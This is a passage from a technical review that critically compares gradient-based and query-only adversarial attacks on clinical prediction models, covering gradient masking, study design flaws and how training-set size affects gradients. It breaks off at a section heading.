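Sometimes a gradient-based attack fails because its settings are wrong, even though the gradient is fine. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular data and found that 13 were adapted from image attacks. Settings that suit images may not suit patient records. On images with brightness from 0 to 1, a common budget is about 0.03, so a step of 0.01 covers about a third of it. On standardised data with a budget of 0.3, the same step covers a thirtieth.

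Rajhans and Khawarey used ten PGD steps of 0.01 on a small neural network and found that PGD did less damage than the one-step fast gradient sign method. They then varied the step size. On the network-intrusion data, average accuracy over all budgets was 0.713 under the one-step attack. Under PGD it was:

| Step size | Average accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.724 |
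| 0.05 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 0.674 |

They attribute PGD's weak results to the projection and write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full budget of 0.30. But those steps add up to only 0.10, so at the larger budgets PGD never got near the edge of the permitted range. This simpler explanation also fits the results in the table.

They recommend setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. This is better than a fixed 0.01, but PGD then reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction, so somewhat larger steps are safer. The rule gives 0.03 for the largest budget, while the best results in the table came from step sizes of 0.05 and 0.10.

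Too few steps can have the same effect. Lee and Chandrakasan compared two networks, one trained with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. After five PGD steps, the penalized network's robust accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for the other. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1%, and its apparent advantage had disappeared.

Standardisation causes a further problem for yes/no fields. If 10% of patients have a diagnosis, the field's standard deviation is 0.3, so changing "no" to "yes" moves it by 3.3 standard deviations. An attack limited to 0.3 standard deviations per field cannot make that change, however many steps it takes. The model may then seem robust to diagnosis changes that the attack could not make. A fair test needs a separate budget for such fields, such as a maximum number of edits.

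Rules that link several fields are harder still, because a gradient step may produce an invalid record. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) deals with this by combining two attacks on tabular data. CAPGD uses gradients and adjusts its own settings, while MOEVA searches without gradients. In tests on four data sets and five types of neural network, the new attacks were more effective than all the earlier ones.

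### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. They list five signs that a gradient attack is not working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than one with repeated steps.
- A query-only attack does better than a white-box attack.
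- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every input.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The second sign is the most important here because it follows from the containment argument. If a query-only attack beats a white-box attack under the same conditions, the white-box attack cannot have been the best one available. Thermometer encoding showed a similar sign before anyone broke it. The developers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples computed on a different network reduced it to 67%.

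Any of these signs can also come from bad settings. Rajhans and Khawarey's neural network showed the first sign because of the step size, and its gradients were fine. Whatever the cause, the measured robustness is too high.

The absence of a sign is much weaker evidence. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, who treats masking as a matter of degree, compared several attacks on networks that classify small photographs. They included the query-only attack SPSA and AutoAttack, in which Croce and Hein combine gradient-based and query-only attacks. These are some of the accuracies at a budget of 8/255:

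| Training method | No attack | One gradient step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial training with one large step | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

On the first network, PGD beat SPSA and came close to AutoAttack, which is the normal pattern. The second network did better under the one-step attack than on unaltered images, but had no protection against repeated steps. Gomes therefore suggests a large gap between one-step and stronger attacks as another sign.

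The last two networks are more worrying because SPSA gives little or no warning. With gradient clipping, SPSA did much worse than PGD, even though AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero. With Adversarial Interpolation, SPSA did only half a percentage point better than PGD, while AutoAttack almost halved the remaining accuracy. The third sign did appear in this case, since PGD with an unlimited budget still left 4% accuracy.

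A query-only attack with few queries can easily lose to a white-box attack even when the gradients are poor. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tests a family of classifiers that compare each input with stored examples. SPSA, a query-only attack, was weaker than PGD, a white-box attack, on all but one type of model, and the study concludes that the other types don't mask their gradients. But for most models SPSA estimated each gradient from only 16 random directions, compared with 256 in Gomes's tests, so it may have lost because its estimates were too noisy. The evidence that one type masks its gradients is therefore more convincing than the evidence that the others don't.

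The third sign also needs care with patient records. An attacker with an unlimited budget should be able to defeat any image classifier by replacing the whole image. In a patient record, age and other fixed fields stay the same and laboratory values have to stay within clinical ranges, so some patients may remain correctly classified however large the budget is. A tester should therefore lift these validity rules for this check only.

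## What direct comparisons have measured

A direct comparison runs a gradient-based attack and a query-only attack on the same clinical prediction model, with the same perturbation budget and rules for valid records. Very few studies do this. Most also change something else, such as the model or the budget, so their headline figures are weaker evidence about the effect of gradient access than they appear.

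### An audit of six clinical models

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, from July 2026, covers six models and two evasion attacks. Its main aim was to test whether AI agents can carry out a security audit from written instructions. The audit also checks whether a model reveals who was in its training data and whether its probabilities match what happens to patients.

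The study used two clinical data sets. The Wisconsin breast cancer data contain 569 tumour samples (455 for training and 114 for testing), each with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The other data set comes from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the intensive-care database that Sun and colleagues used. It has 57,839 training records and 12,395 test records, and the models predict death in hospital from six vital signs, age and sex. For each data set, the study tested a logistic regression, a random forest with recalibrated probabilities, and an XGBoost model trained partly on altered records.

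The gradient-based attack is the fast gradient sign method. Two of the three model types have no useful gradients, so the attack uses gradients from a surrogate, a logistic regression trained on 30% of the training data. This makes it a transfer attack, and the study includes no white-box attack. The score is 1 minus the drop in AUC on 100 test patients.

The query-only attack starts from 50 correctly classified patients. It moves each one in a straight line towards the nearest patient of the other class, in steps of 0.05, and stops when the label changes or after 100 steps. The score is the average number of steps divided by 100. The attack is loosely based on the Boundary Attack but, unlike it, does not search for a shorter route.

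| Data | Model | Score under surrogate gradients | Score under straight-line walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.974 |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 |
| Breast cancer | XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.232 |
| Intensive care | Random forest | 0.324 | 0.416 |
| Intensive care | XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.440 |

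Higher scores are meant to indicate a safer model. None of the scores is an attack success rate, and changes in AUC and numbers of steps are in different units, so the table can't show which attack was stronger.

The breast cancer scores also depend heavily on the units of measurement, because the inputs are not standardised. The gradient attack could change every value by 0.15. In these data, the average smoothness of the nuclei runs from about 0.05 to 0.16, while their average area runs from about 140 to 2,500. The attack could push smoothness to an impossible value below zero while barely changing the area. The walk covers at most 5 units in total, but two patients can differ by hundreds of units in area alone, so most walks probably ended long before they reached the other patient. The near-perfect scores in the last column are poor evidence of robustness.

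The score of 0.004 for logistic regression is also easy to misread. The model's AUC fell by 0.996, from above 0.99 to almost zero, so the altered records made it rank patients almost exactly backwards. Random guessing would have given an AUC of about 0.5.

The intensive-care results are more informative because the inputs are standardised. The average walk for logistic regression took 23 steps, or about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 standard deviations for the random forest and 2.2 for XGBoost. But the walk changes every input, including age and sex, so many of the altered records would be invalid. The random forest's AUC fell by 0.676, a surprisingly large drop for changes of only 0.05 standard deviations. Most intensive-care patients survive, so the 100 test patients probably included few deaths, which would make the AUC imprecise.

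The study acknowledges that it can't separate two possible explanations for XGBoost's perfect scores under the gradient attack. Training on altered records may have worked, or the surrogate may never have found a direction that affected XGBoost's predictions. The difference matters for the final rating because the gradient score makes up 35% of the total. The XGBoost model for breast cancer scored 90.4 out of 100 and was rated "production". With the random forest's gradient score of 0.521, it would have scored 73.6 and been rated "conditional".

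The Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 agents each completed all 18 audits, and the GPT-4o agent completed 11 of 18. Claude took about 25 minutes to complete a full set of six audits. The agents worked from pseudocode and passed if their scores were close to reference values computed with the same attacks. An agent could therefore pass even if the attack was too weak to find a model's errors.

### MedAttacker against LAVA

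All the studies here except Liu's work on questionnaires date from before 2025 and tested older attacks and models. In 2021, Ye and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison on coded patient records. They ran their query-only attack, MedAttacker, and the gradient-based LAVA on the same network, RETAIN, using insurance claims. The limit of five code replacements in at most 20 visits apparently applied to both attacks.

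MedAttacker first estimates which parts of the record matter. For each visit, it compares the prediction from all visits up to that point with the prediction from all earlier visits. For each code, it compares the predictions with and without that code:

contribution of visit t = F(visits 1 to t) − F(visits 1 to t − 1)

saliency of code c = F(record) − F(record without c)

These scores become starting probabilities. The attack randomly draws a visit, then a code within it, with higher-scoring positions more likely to be drawn. It tries up to ten replacement codes from the same clinical category and keeps the one that changes the prediction most. After up to five replacements, it raises the probability of positions that led to large changes and starts again from the original record. This is a form of reinforcement learning. The random draws let the attack try combinations that a fixed ranking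 would miss.

Ye and colleagues don't report how many queries the attack takes. For a patient with twenty visits and about four codes per visit, computing the starting scores takes roughly 105 queries, and each attempt can add 50. They set one parameter to 500 without explaining it. If that is the number of attempts, attacking a single patient could take about 25,000 queries.

The table shows the share of all test patients whose predictions each attack turned into errors. Ye and colleagues adapted PWWS, a query-only attack designed for text, to records. It also tests replacements, but ranks the positions once and doesn't learn from repeated attempts.

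| Data | All cases | Test patients | LAVA | MedAttacker | PWWS | Random replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 12,320 | 1,848 | 12.34% | 8.98% | 8.77% | 0.97% |
| Kidney disease | 11,240 | 1,686 | 10.85% | 8.84% | 9.13% | 0.59% |
| Dementia | 9,540 | 1,431 | 11.39% | 14.68% | 14.26% | 1.26% |

LAVA outperformed MedAttacker on heart failure and kidney disease, but MedAttacker did better on dementia, where it fooled the model on 210 patients and LAVA fooled it on about 163. That gap is probably too large to come only from the choice of test patients. Ye and colleagues suggest that the smaller data set led to inaccurate gradients. They didn't test this explanation, which the next section examines.

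A simpler possible explanation is that gradient estimates can be badly wrong for a change as large as replacing a code, whereas MedAttacker and PWWS try each replacement and measure the new prediction. PWWS also beat LAVA on dementia, so reinforcement learning can't be the main reason that query-only attacks won there. A test on another network, HiTANet, also suggests that trying replacements matters most. MedAttacker's success rate on heart failure was 23.05%, but it fell to 18.02% when the attack chose replacements at random. Removing the two-stage choice of visit and code reduced it only to 20.83%, and starting with equal probabilities reduced it to 22.19%.

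LAVA is also designed to avoid detection, which may have made it succeed less often. An attacker with RETAIN's parameters could have run MedAttacker too, or used gradients to shortlist replacements and then tested each one, so the dementia result shows that LAVA was not the best white-box attack on that model.

Ye and colleagues didn't run LAVA on the other two networks, HiTANet and SAnD. MedAttacker's success rates were between 21.89% and 26.83% on HiTANet. On SAnD, a transformer, they were 3.46% for heart failure, 12.93% for kidney disease and 4.40% for dementia. Ye and colleagues recommend transformers because of the low rates for heart failure and dementia, but for kidney disease MedAttacker succeeded more often on SAnD than on RETAIN.

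The limits on the attack made a large difference. On HiTANet, allowing 15 replacements instead of five raised the success rate for heart failure from 23.05% to 30.52%. Keeping five replacements but opening up 40 visits instead of 20 raised it to 31.33%. (The limits for SurvAttack, the query-only attack on kidney injury models, allowed far more edits, so its results don't belong on the same scale.)

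In one example, replacing three diagnosis codes lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. The attack changed low back pain to a neck condition, one chronic lung disease to another, and alcohol abuse to alcohol dependence in remission. Each new code belongs to the same category as the old one, but the patient's next two visits still list alcohol abuse, so someone reading the whole record might notice the change.

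### A questionnaire and seven budgets

Liu's 2025 study of a questionnaire system that predicts death within four years gives no separate result for query-only attacks, so it can't show how much access to gradients matters. Five of the six attacks tested were gradient-based. The sixth was AutoAttack, which normally includes the query-only Square Attack. Liu describes it that way in the main text, but the appendix describes it as a combination of three gradient-based attacks.

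The study still shows how much a success rate depends on the budget. Liu scaled every answer from −1 to 1 and used seven budgets between 0.1 and 2.0. The overall success rates, from about 33% for the fast gradient sign method to 64.70% for AutoAttack, are averages over all seven. Across the budgets, the success rate ranged from 18% to 57% for the fast gradient sign method and from 37% to 91% for AutoAttack.

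At a budget of 0.3, the attack can change a person's age by ten years. At 2.0, the largest budget, it can replace any answer with any other, subject only to the medical rules. "No" and "yes" are two units apart on this scale, so a smaller budget leaves a changed answer somewhere in between unless the repair step rounds it. An average over such different conditions doesn't correspond to any particular attacker.

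Liu's figure of 97.6% for clinical plausibility is the share of attack and budget combinations (41 of 42) that passed the first check, which covers the ranges of single values. Thirty-five combinations preserved the expected correlations, and 40 satisfied every rule after repair. The figure doesn't count individual records, so the share of altered records that were plausible could be higher or lower.

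### Chest X-rays and the meaning of "black-box"

Samuel Finlayson and colleagues drew wide attention to attacks on medical models with a 2019 article in *Science*. According to Liu, they tested white-box and black-box attacks on a system for detecting diabetic disease, with success rates of 15% to 25%. Liu compares these rates with those for the questionnaire, but the comparison doesn't support Liu's conclusion that models for tabular data are more vulnerable than models for images. Liu's averages for the questionnaire include budgets that allow any answer to change completely, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' changes were too small to see. Liu also doesn't specify which attack or level of access produced the 15% to 25%.

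Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, reported a much larger gap between the two levels of access. Their models sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, pneumonia and no disease. They trained a VGG-19 network on 4,000 images per class. Most of the COVID-19 images were rotated, shifted or mirrored copies of about 1,600 originals. They attacked this network using its own gradients, then tested the same altered images on a different network, COVID-Net. The budget for each image was a random value between 0.8 and 8, apparently in brightness steps out of 255.

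| Images | VGG-19, attacked directly | COVID-Net, attacked by transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 87% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 8% | 64% |
| Projected gradient descent | 8% | 67% |

If the attacks corrected none of the models' existing mistakes, the success rate was 91% on VGG-19, but only 26% and 23% on COVID-Net. Both the access and the model differ between the columns, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of access, though people often have such results in mind when they say that black-box attacks are weak. Kansal and colleagues didn't attack COVID-Net with its own gradients, so some of the gap may be because COVID-Net is harder to fool. They also didn't transfer the images to a second VGG-19 network, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the change of architecture.

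The transfer attack also made no use of COVID-Net's predictions. A query-only attacker could have kept adjusting each image until COVID-Net misclassified it, an approach the Square Attack uses effectively on ordinary photographs. The 64% and 67% accuracies were therefore measured on one fixed set of images, and an attacker who can query the model would probably lower them further.

Projected gradient descent, usually the stronger attack, did slightly worse than the one-step method on COVID-Net. Repeated steps can fit an image closely to features of the surrogate model that another network may not share.

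Kansal and colleagues then placed a filter in front of each network to remove the alterations. VGG-19's accuracy rose from 8% to 82%. They describe this as a white-box result, but they had computed the altered images on the network without the filter. An attacker with full access would compute gradients through the filter as well, so the 82% may overstate the protection. On COVID-Net, the same filter lowered accuracy from 64% to 33%, and the filtered network no longer correctly identified any cases of COVID-19 or pneumonia.

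### Gradients and genetic search under the same rules

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) has the best-controlled comparison on structured patient data, testing the gradient-based CAPGD and the gradient-free MOEVA on the same models, with the same budget and validity rules. One of its four data sets is clinical. It comes from the 2020 WiDS data science competition and covers 91,713 intensive-care patients, of whom 8.6% died. It has 186 fields and 30 rules that relate fields to each other. The other three data sets cover phishing websites, loans and network traffic.

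CAPGD is a version of Auto-PGD for records that have to obey rules. It subtracts a penalty for every broken rule from the loss:

L′ = L − Σ penalty(rule)

For example, if the day's lowest blood pressure can't exceed the highest, the penalty is max(0, lowest − highest). It is zero for a valid record and grows with the violation, so its gradient points the attack back towards valid records. When a field must equal a formula, such as a total, the attack also recalculates that field after each step, since small steps rarely produce exact equality. CAPGD takes ten steps from the original record and ten from a random starting point within the budget, and adjusts the step size as Auto-PGD does.

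MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered records and creates new ones by combining and randomly changing existing ones. It selects the records that do best at lowering the score of the correct class, staying close to the original and satisfying the rules. These aims can conflict, so a record may be selected because it does well on one of them. With 100 generations of 100 new records each, MOEVA needs about 10,000 predictions per patient, while CAPGD needs about 20 gradient calculations.

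The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only for patients on whom CAPGD fails.

The researchers attacked only patients who died, so accuracy here means the share of deaths that a model correctly predicted. An altered record had to stay within a straight-line distance of 0.5 and satisfy every rule, or else it counted as a failed attack. These are the results for five neural networks on the WiDS data, with the running time of each experiment in brackets:

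| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 48.0% (3 s) | 59.2% (65 s) | 45.9% (49 s) |
| RLN | 77.5% | 61.8% (3 s) | 67.7% (52 s) | 60.9% (49 s) |
| VIME | 72.3% | 51.4% (2 s) | 59.4% (48 s) | 50.3% (41 s) |
| STG | 77.6% | 65.1% (3 s) | 68.8% (64 s) | 63.8% (59 s) |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% (5 s) | 13.9% (77 s) | 5.3% (25 s) |

CAPGD beat MOEVA on all five networks and was roughly 15 to 24 times as fast. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs of each attack with five random seeds. MOEVA would be slower still for an attacker who has to send queries remotely, since 10,000 queries per patient take more than five minutes even at 1,800 queries a minute.

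The researchers describe gradient-based attacks on tables as faster but less successful than search. That is true of their results overall. MOEVA, a search attack, fooled the models on 953 records where the gradient-based CAPGD and another search attack both failed. CAPGD was the only one of the three to succeed on 477 records. On the clinical data, however, CAPGD had more of these unique successes than MOEVA.

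The network traffic data account for much of this difference. CAPGD didn't lower the accuracy of any of the five networks there, while MOEVA lowered VIME's from 95.1% to 40.8% and TabNet's from 96.1% to zero. These data have 360 rules, two of which each require one sum of fields to equal another and involve 90 fields. With only the 34 rules that limit the number of bytes per packet, CAPGD reduced VIME's accuracy to zero. The gradients were therefore informative, but the attack couldn't satisfy the full set of rules. A hospital record with many totals, averages and derived scores could cause the same problem, and the 30 rules for the WiDS data may be too few to reveal it.

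The choice of gradient attack mattered more than the choice between gradients and search. CPGD, an earlier gradient attack with a fixed schedule of step sizes, reduced TabNet's accuracy on the WiDS data only from 79.7% to 76.0%. MOEVA, a search attack, reduced it to 13.9%, so comparing only these two would have made search look far better than gradients. CAPGD without its adjustable step size reduced accuracy to 42.3%.

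Giving either part of CAA more computation lowered accuracy by similar amounts. With 100 gradient steps instead of 10, accuracy under CAA fell from 45.9% to 42.4% on TabTransformer and from 5.3% to 1.6% on TabNet. With 1,000 generations of MOEVA instead of 100, it fell to 41.2% on TabTransformer and 0.9% on TabNet. The table therefore compares the attacks at particular settings and doesn't show how low either could push accuracy.

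The researchers also attacked tree ensembles, which have no gradients for CAPGD to use. On the WiDS data, querying these models directly was clearly more effective than transferring attacks from neural networks. MOEVA, which queries the target, lowered a random forest's accuracy from 52.2% to 5.2% and an XGBoost model's from 80.4% to 38.0%. Records that CAA had altered to fool the neural networks lowered accuracy only to 14.1% and 60.7%, even with whichever of the five networks worked best as a surrogate.

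Measuring robust accuracy only on patients who died can make a defence look better than it is. Three of the networks had a robust accuracy of 100% on the WiDS data after adversarial training with artificial patient records added to the training data. A model that predicted death for everybody would get the same result. The reported figures don't include these networks' accuracy on survivors, so we can't tell whether they did this.

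### Queries against transfer

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of attacker who cannot see the model's internals, one who can query it freely and one who gets a single query. Its clinical data come from the same WiDS competition and, after cleaning, cover 83,978 patients and 74 fields, 45 of which the attacker could change. The other two data sets concern hateful Twitter users and the quality of streamed video.

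Itzhakev and colleagues attacked four tree ensembles with accuracies between 77% and 80% on the intensive-care data. Their query-only attacks were versions of the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump that keep values within allowed ranges and leave fixed fields unchanged. For the transfer attacks, they trained a neural network on separate data and used its gradients to compute changes to two important fields at a time, plus a correlated one. Five versions of the transfer attack differed in how they chose the fields.

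They tested 1,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom had died, all correctly classified by both the target and the surrogate:

| Attack on the intensive-care models | Success rate, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 98.6–99.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 97.9–99.2% |
| Transfer, fields chosen by importance | 16.1–48.9% |
| Transfer, fields chosen at random | 8.2–21.4% |

The altered records fooled the surrogate in 87% to 89% of cases, so most of the failures occurred in the transfer to the target. Choosing fields by their importance in a separately trained tree ensemble helped considerably, probably because the target relied on similar fields.

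The setup even gave the transfer attacks a small advantage. To balance the classes, Itzhakev and colleagues duplicated the records of patients who died, then divided the data between the target and surrogate models. Copies of the same record could therefore end up in both training sets, which would make the two models more alike.

Both query-only attacks start from a record that the model already puts in the wrong class, so without a limit on the distance from the original, they succeed as soon as they find such a record. Their near-perfect success rate therefore doesn't show whether the final change was one laboratory value or half the record.

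The attacks also used very different numbers of queries. The transfer attack sends one query per patient. HopSkipJump ran for up to 50 iterations, starting with 500 queries to estimate a direction and normally using more in each later iteration. By the usual schedule, 50 iterations take about 120,000 queries for one patient. The results therefore apply much better to a hospital that is testing its own model and can make as many queries as it likes than to an outsider who wants to avoid notice.

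The gap was much smaller on a model of video quality, where only nine of 23 fields could change. The Boundary Attack succeeded on 82.6% of records, HopSkipJump on 57.6% and the transfer attacks on about 50%.

Itzhakev and colleagues took more care than most to keep the altered records valid. Some fields in the intensive-care data, such as a diagnosis category from the APACHE severity score, depend on information that the data set doesn't fully contain. They trained regression models to predict four such fields from the rest of the record, and updated those fields whenever the attack changed something else. This keeps the record roughly consistent, but a model can predict a number between two diagnosis codes, which may not correspond to any diagnosis. The method also can't handle circular dependencies between fields.

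### Comparisons on shared terms

The toy patient shows how much unequal budgets can distort a comparison. With a budget of 0.1 per value, no attack can remove the high-risk flag, so a white-box attack has a success rate of 0%. HopSkipJump, with no limit on its changes, removes the flag by moving the record a distance of 0.245, so its success rate is 100%. Someone who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that querying the model is better than having its parameters.

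Only two of these studies ran a gradient-based and a query-only attack on the same clinical model under the same limit. Ye and colleagues tested one network on three data sets, and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested five networks on one data set. The gradient-based attack did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the comparison on dementia data, which probably did not use the best gradient-based attack available.

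The seven-out-of-eight result comes from a small and uneven sample. Five of the comparisons use the same patients, and all eight use neural networks, so none covers logistic regression or tree ensembles, which are common in hospitals. The margins also differ a lot. CAPGD led MOEVA by 3.7 to 11.2 percentage points on the WiDS data, while Kansal and colleagues found a gap of more than 50 points between direct and transfer attacks on X-rays.

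The studies also apply different validity rules, which is another reason not to combine their results. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts a record that breaks a rule as a failed attack, and Ye and colleagues allow only replacements from the same category. The 2026 audit has no such check, so a record with a sex value halfway between male and female can count as a successful attack. A model tested under strict rules will look safer than the same model tested under none, whatever access the attacker has.

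## How training data set size changes gradients

On the dementia claims, the gradient-based attack LAVA did worse than the query-only MedAttacker, and Ye and colleagues suggested that the smaller data set had made the gradients inaccurate. People who call gradients unreliable can mean three different things:

- The gradient is wrong for the model under attack.
- The gradient is right, but it is too small or changes too abruptly to guide an attack.
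- The gradient is right and usable, but a model trained on other patients would have a different one.

The number of training patients strongly affects whether two models' gradients point in the same direction. It can also change how usable a model's gradient is, but it does not affect whether that gradient is correct.

### The gradient of the fitted model

A logistic model's input gradient is (p − y)wᵢ. This formula uses the fitted weights and doesn't include the number of training patients. Backpropagation also computes a neural network's input gradient from its fitted weights, and the result is exact apart from rounding.

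Suppose the toy model had a fourth input, heart rate, with a true weight of 0.15, and a hospital with only 200 training patients estimated that weight as −0.10. The fitted model would wrongly predict lower risk for patients with faster heart rates, but its gradient would still correctly describe how its predictions change with the input. An attacker who wanted to remove the high-risk flag would therefore raise the recorded heart rate. One who relied on medical knowledge instead of the gradient would lower it, which would increase the predicted risk.

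This rules out the simplest version of Ye and colleagues' explanation. LAVA used the gradients of the same network it attacked, so a lack of data can't have made them wrong. They may have poorly predicted the effect of a change as large as replacing a code, or the network may have masked them. The dementia data set was also only 23% smaller than the heart failure data set, on which LAVA did better than MedAttacker. That difference seems too small to have reversed the result by itself.

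### Larger training sets and smaller gradients

The amount of training data affects gradients through the model's confidence, because saturation makes gradients vanish when a model is very confident. A logistic model trained on too little data can become overconfident. With few patients and many fields, some combination of weights often separates the training patients perfectly by outcome. Doubling all the weights and the intercept then makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing until a penalty on large weights or a limit on training time stops them.

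Perfect separation is much less likely with many patients. Some patients with nearly identical records die and others survive, and a model that makes confident wrong predictions for either group incurs a high loss. More data should therefore usually make a clinical risk score less likely to saturate.

Images with obvious labels can behave differently. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) trained undefended networks on growing subsets of three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs), with each subset containing all the smaller ones. To go beyond the original collections, they trained another network to generate labelled images and added those. They then attacked correctly classified test images with the fast gradient sign method (with and without a random first step), projected gradient descent (PGD),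 and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

As the training data grew, the share of images on which the attacks failed first fell and then rose to nearly 100%. The rise began earliest for the digits and latest for the photographs, and it began later under Carlini and Wagner's attack than under the others. The researchers conjecture that a small data set gives the network a simple boundary between classes, while more data make the boundary more accurate but also more intricate, which leaves more places for an attack to cross it. In their account, only a much larger data set brings the boundary close to the true one. They warn of a "robustness trap", in which adding a moderate amount of data makes a model more accurate but easier to fool.

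As the training set grew, the median gradient size shrank and the median confidence rose towards 100%. Sun, Zhu and Lin conclude that high confidence caused the small gradients. They call the result real robustness rather than gradient masking because their networks had no complex defence.

That argument isn't enough, because networks without defences can also mask their gradients, as the ballot classifiers did. Shrinking gradients are also weak evidence of robustness, since scaling up the toy model's weights removed its gradient without making the patient any harder to reclassify.

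The fast gradient sign method and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a model's high confidence alone stops them only if it makes the gradient so small that it rounds to zero. The researchers report the median gradient size but not how many gradients were exactly zero, so it's unclear how often this happened.

Their experiment with network size gives another reason for caution. Wider networks also had smaller gradients and better resisted the fast gradient sign method and PGD. But they remained vulnerable to Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the researchers concluded that the extra width gave no real robustness. Small gradients therefore accompanied robustness that they considered real in only one of the two experiments.

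The best evidence for their reading is that larger data sets eventually helped against Carlini and Wagner's attack too. That attack uses the gap between logits, so high confidence affects it less. But it still follows gradients, and it can fail if it runs for too few steps or its penalty is badly chosen. The data-size experiments included no query-only attack, so they don't rule out gradient masking. Running random search or HopSkipJump on the same networks would have been a useful check.

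The generated images also complicate the result. They came from a network trained on the same training images, so they added variety but no new photographs or digits. At the largest sizes, the experiment measured the effect of generated images as much as the effect of more data.

### When more data can't help

Sun, Zhu and Lin expect accuracy and robustness to converge once there is enough data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data distributions the two never converge, even with unlimited data.

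Their example has one strong input, which matches the true label 95% of the time, and d weak ones. Each weak input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean +η in one class and −η in the other. If η is 3/√d, a model that ignores the strong input and averages the weak ones is right 99.9% of the time. But if an attacker shifts every weak input by 2η towards the other class, the weak inputs follow that class's distribution, and the model's accuracy falls to 0.1%.

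With 912 weak inputs, as many as there are values in the intensive-care record described earlier, η would be about 0.1. A budget of 0.2 standard deviations would then be enough. (Real intensive-care values are strongly related to each other, so they would give a model much less information than 912 independent inputs.)

Tsipras and colleagues show that on these data, any model with 99% accuracy, whether or not it uses averaging, has a robust accuracy of at most 19% at that budget. A model that uses only the strong input gets 95% for both standard and robust accuracy. Training on more patients can't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the data's distribution, not from errors in estimating it.

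The proof is consistent with the image experiments, since digits and clothing may allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. But it shows that even a very large hospital data set may not make a model safe. Clinical data often combine a few strong predictors with many weak ones, although clinical models rarely approach 99% accuracy.

The example also suggests why attacks transfer between models. Two models trained on separate large samples learn to use the same weak inputs, so shifting those inputs causes errors in both. Tsipras and colleagues note that a model trained on limited data can also learn to use weak inputs that predict the label only by chance. These chance predictors differ between samples.

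### Would other patients give the same direction?

In logistic regression, every patient's gradient is a multiple of the same list of weights, so calculating how precisely n training patients determine each weight shows how much the gradient's direction depends on the sample.

Training minimises the total loss. The first derivative of the total loss with respect to wᵢ, and then the second, are

Σ (p − y)xᵢ and Σ p(1 − p)xᵢ²,

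where both sums run over the training patients. At the fitted weights, the first derivative is zero. At the true weights it usually isn't, because chance affects who deteriorates. Each outcome y has a variance of p(1 − p), so the first derivative has a variance of Σ p(1 − p)xᵢ². This is the same as the second derivative, so call both I.

The fitted weight differs from the true one by roughly the first derivative divided by I. Its variance is therefore I/I², or 1/I, and its standard error is 1/√I. For standardised inputs, the average of xᵢ² is 1. If p(1 − p) averages 0.1, as it would if every patient had a risk of about 11%, then I is about 0.1n and

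standard error ≈ 1/√(0.1n).

If the errors follow a bell curve, this gives the chance that a fitted weight has the wrong sign:

| Training patients | Standard error | Wrong sign if the true weight is 0.15 | Wrong sign if the true weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.22 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 0.14 | 14% | 0.001% |
| 2,000 | 0.071 | 1.7% | practically never |
| 20,000 | 0.022 | practically never | practically never |

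A surrogate trained on a small sample gives a reliable gradient direction for strong predictors but not for weak ones. In the toy model, creatinine has a weight of 0.6 and lactate 0.9, and a surrogate trained on 200 patients would almost always get both signs right. If the model also used heart rate, a weak predictor, an attack based on that surrogate would change it in the wrong direction a quarter of the time.

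The calculation assumes that patients are independent, the logistic model has the right form, and the developer used no penalty on large weights. It also assumes that p(1 − p) is unrelated to the size of xᵢ and that the inputs are unrelated to each other. The last assumption is often badly wrong in medicine. If the other inputs explain a share R² of an input's variation, the standard error of that input's weight grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − R²). With an R² of 0.75, the standard error doubles, and at 200 patients the estimate of a true weight of 0.15 has the wrong sign 37% of the time.

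Rare diagnoses are another problem because the bell curve poorly approximates the distribution of their fitted weights in small samples. If 1% of patients have a diagnosis, a sample of 200 contains about two patients with it. If neither deteriorates, the best-fitting weight for that diagnosis is infinitely negative.

### What a noisy direction does to an attack

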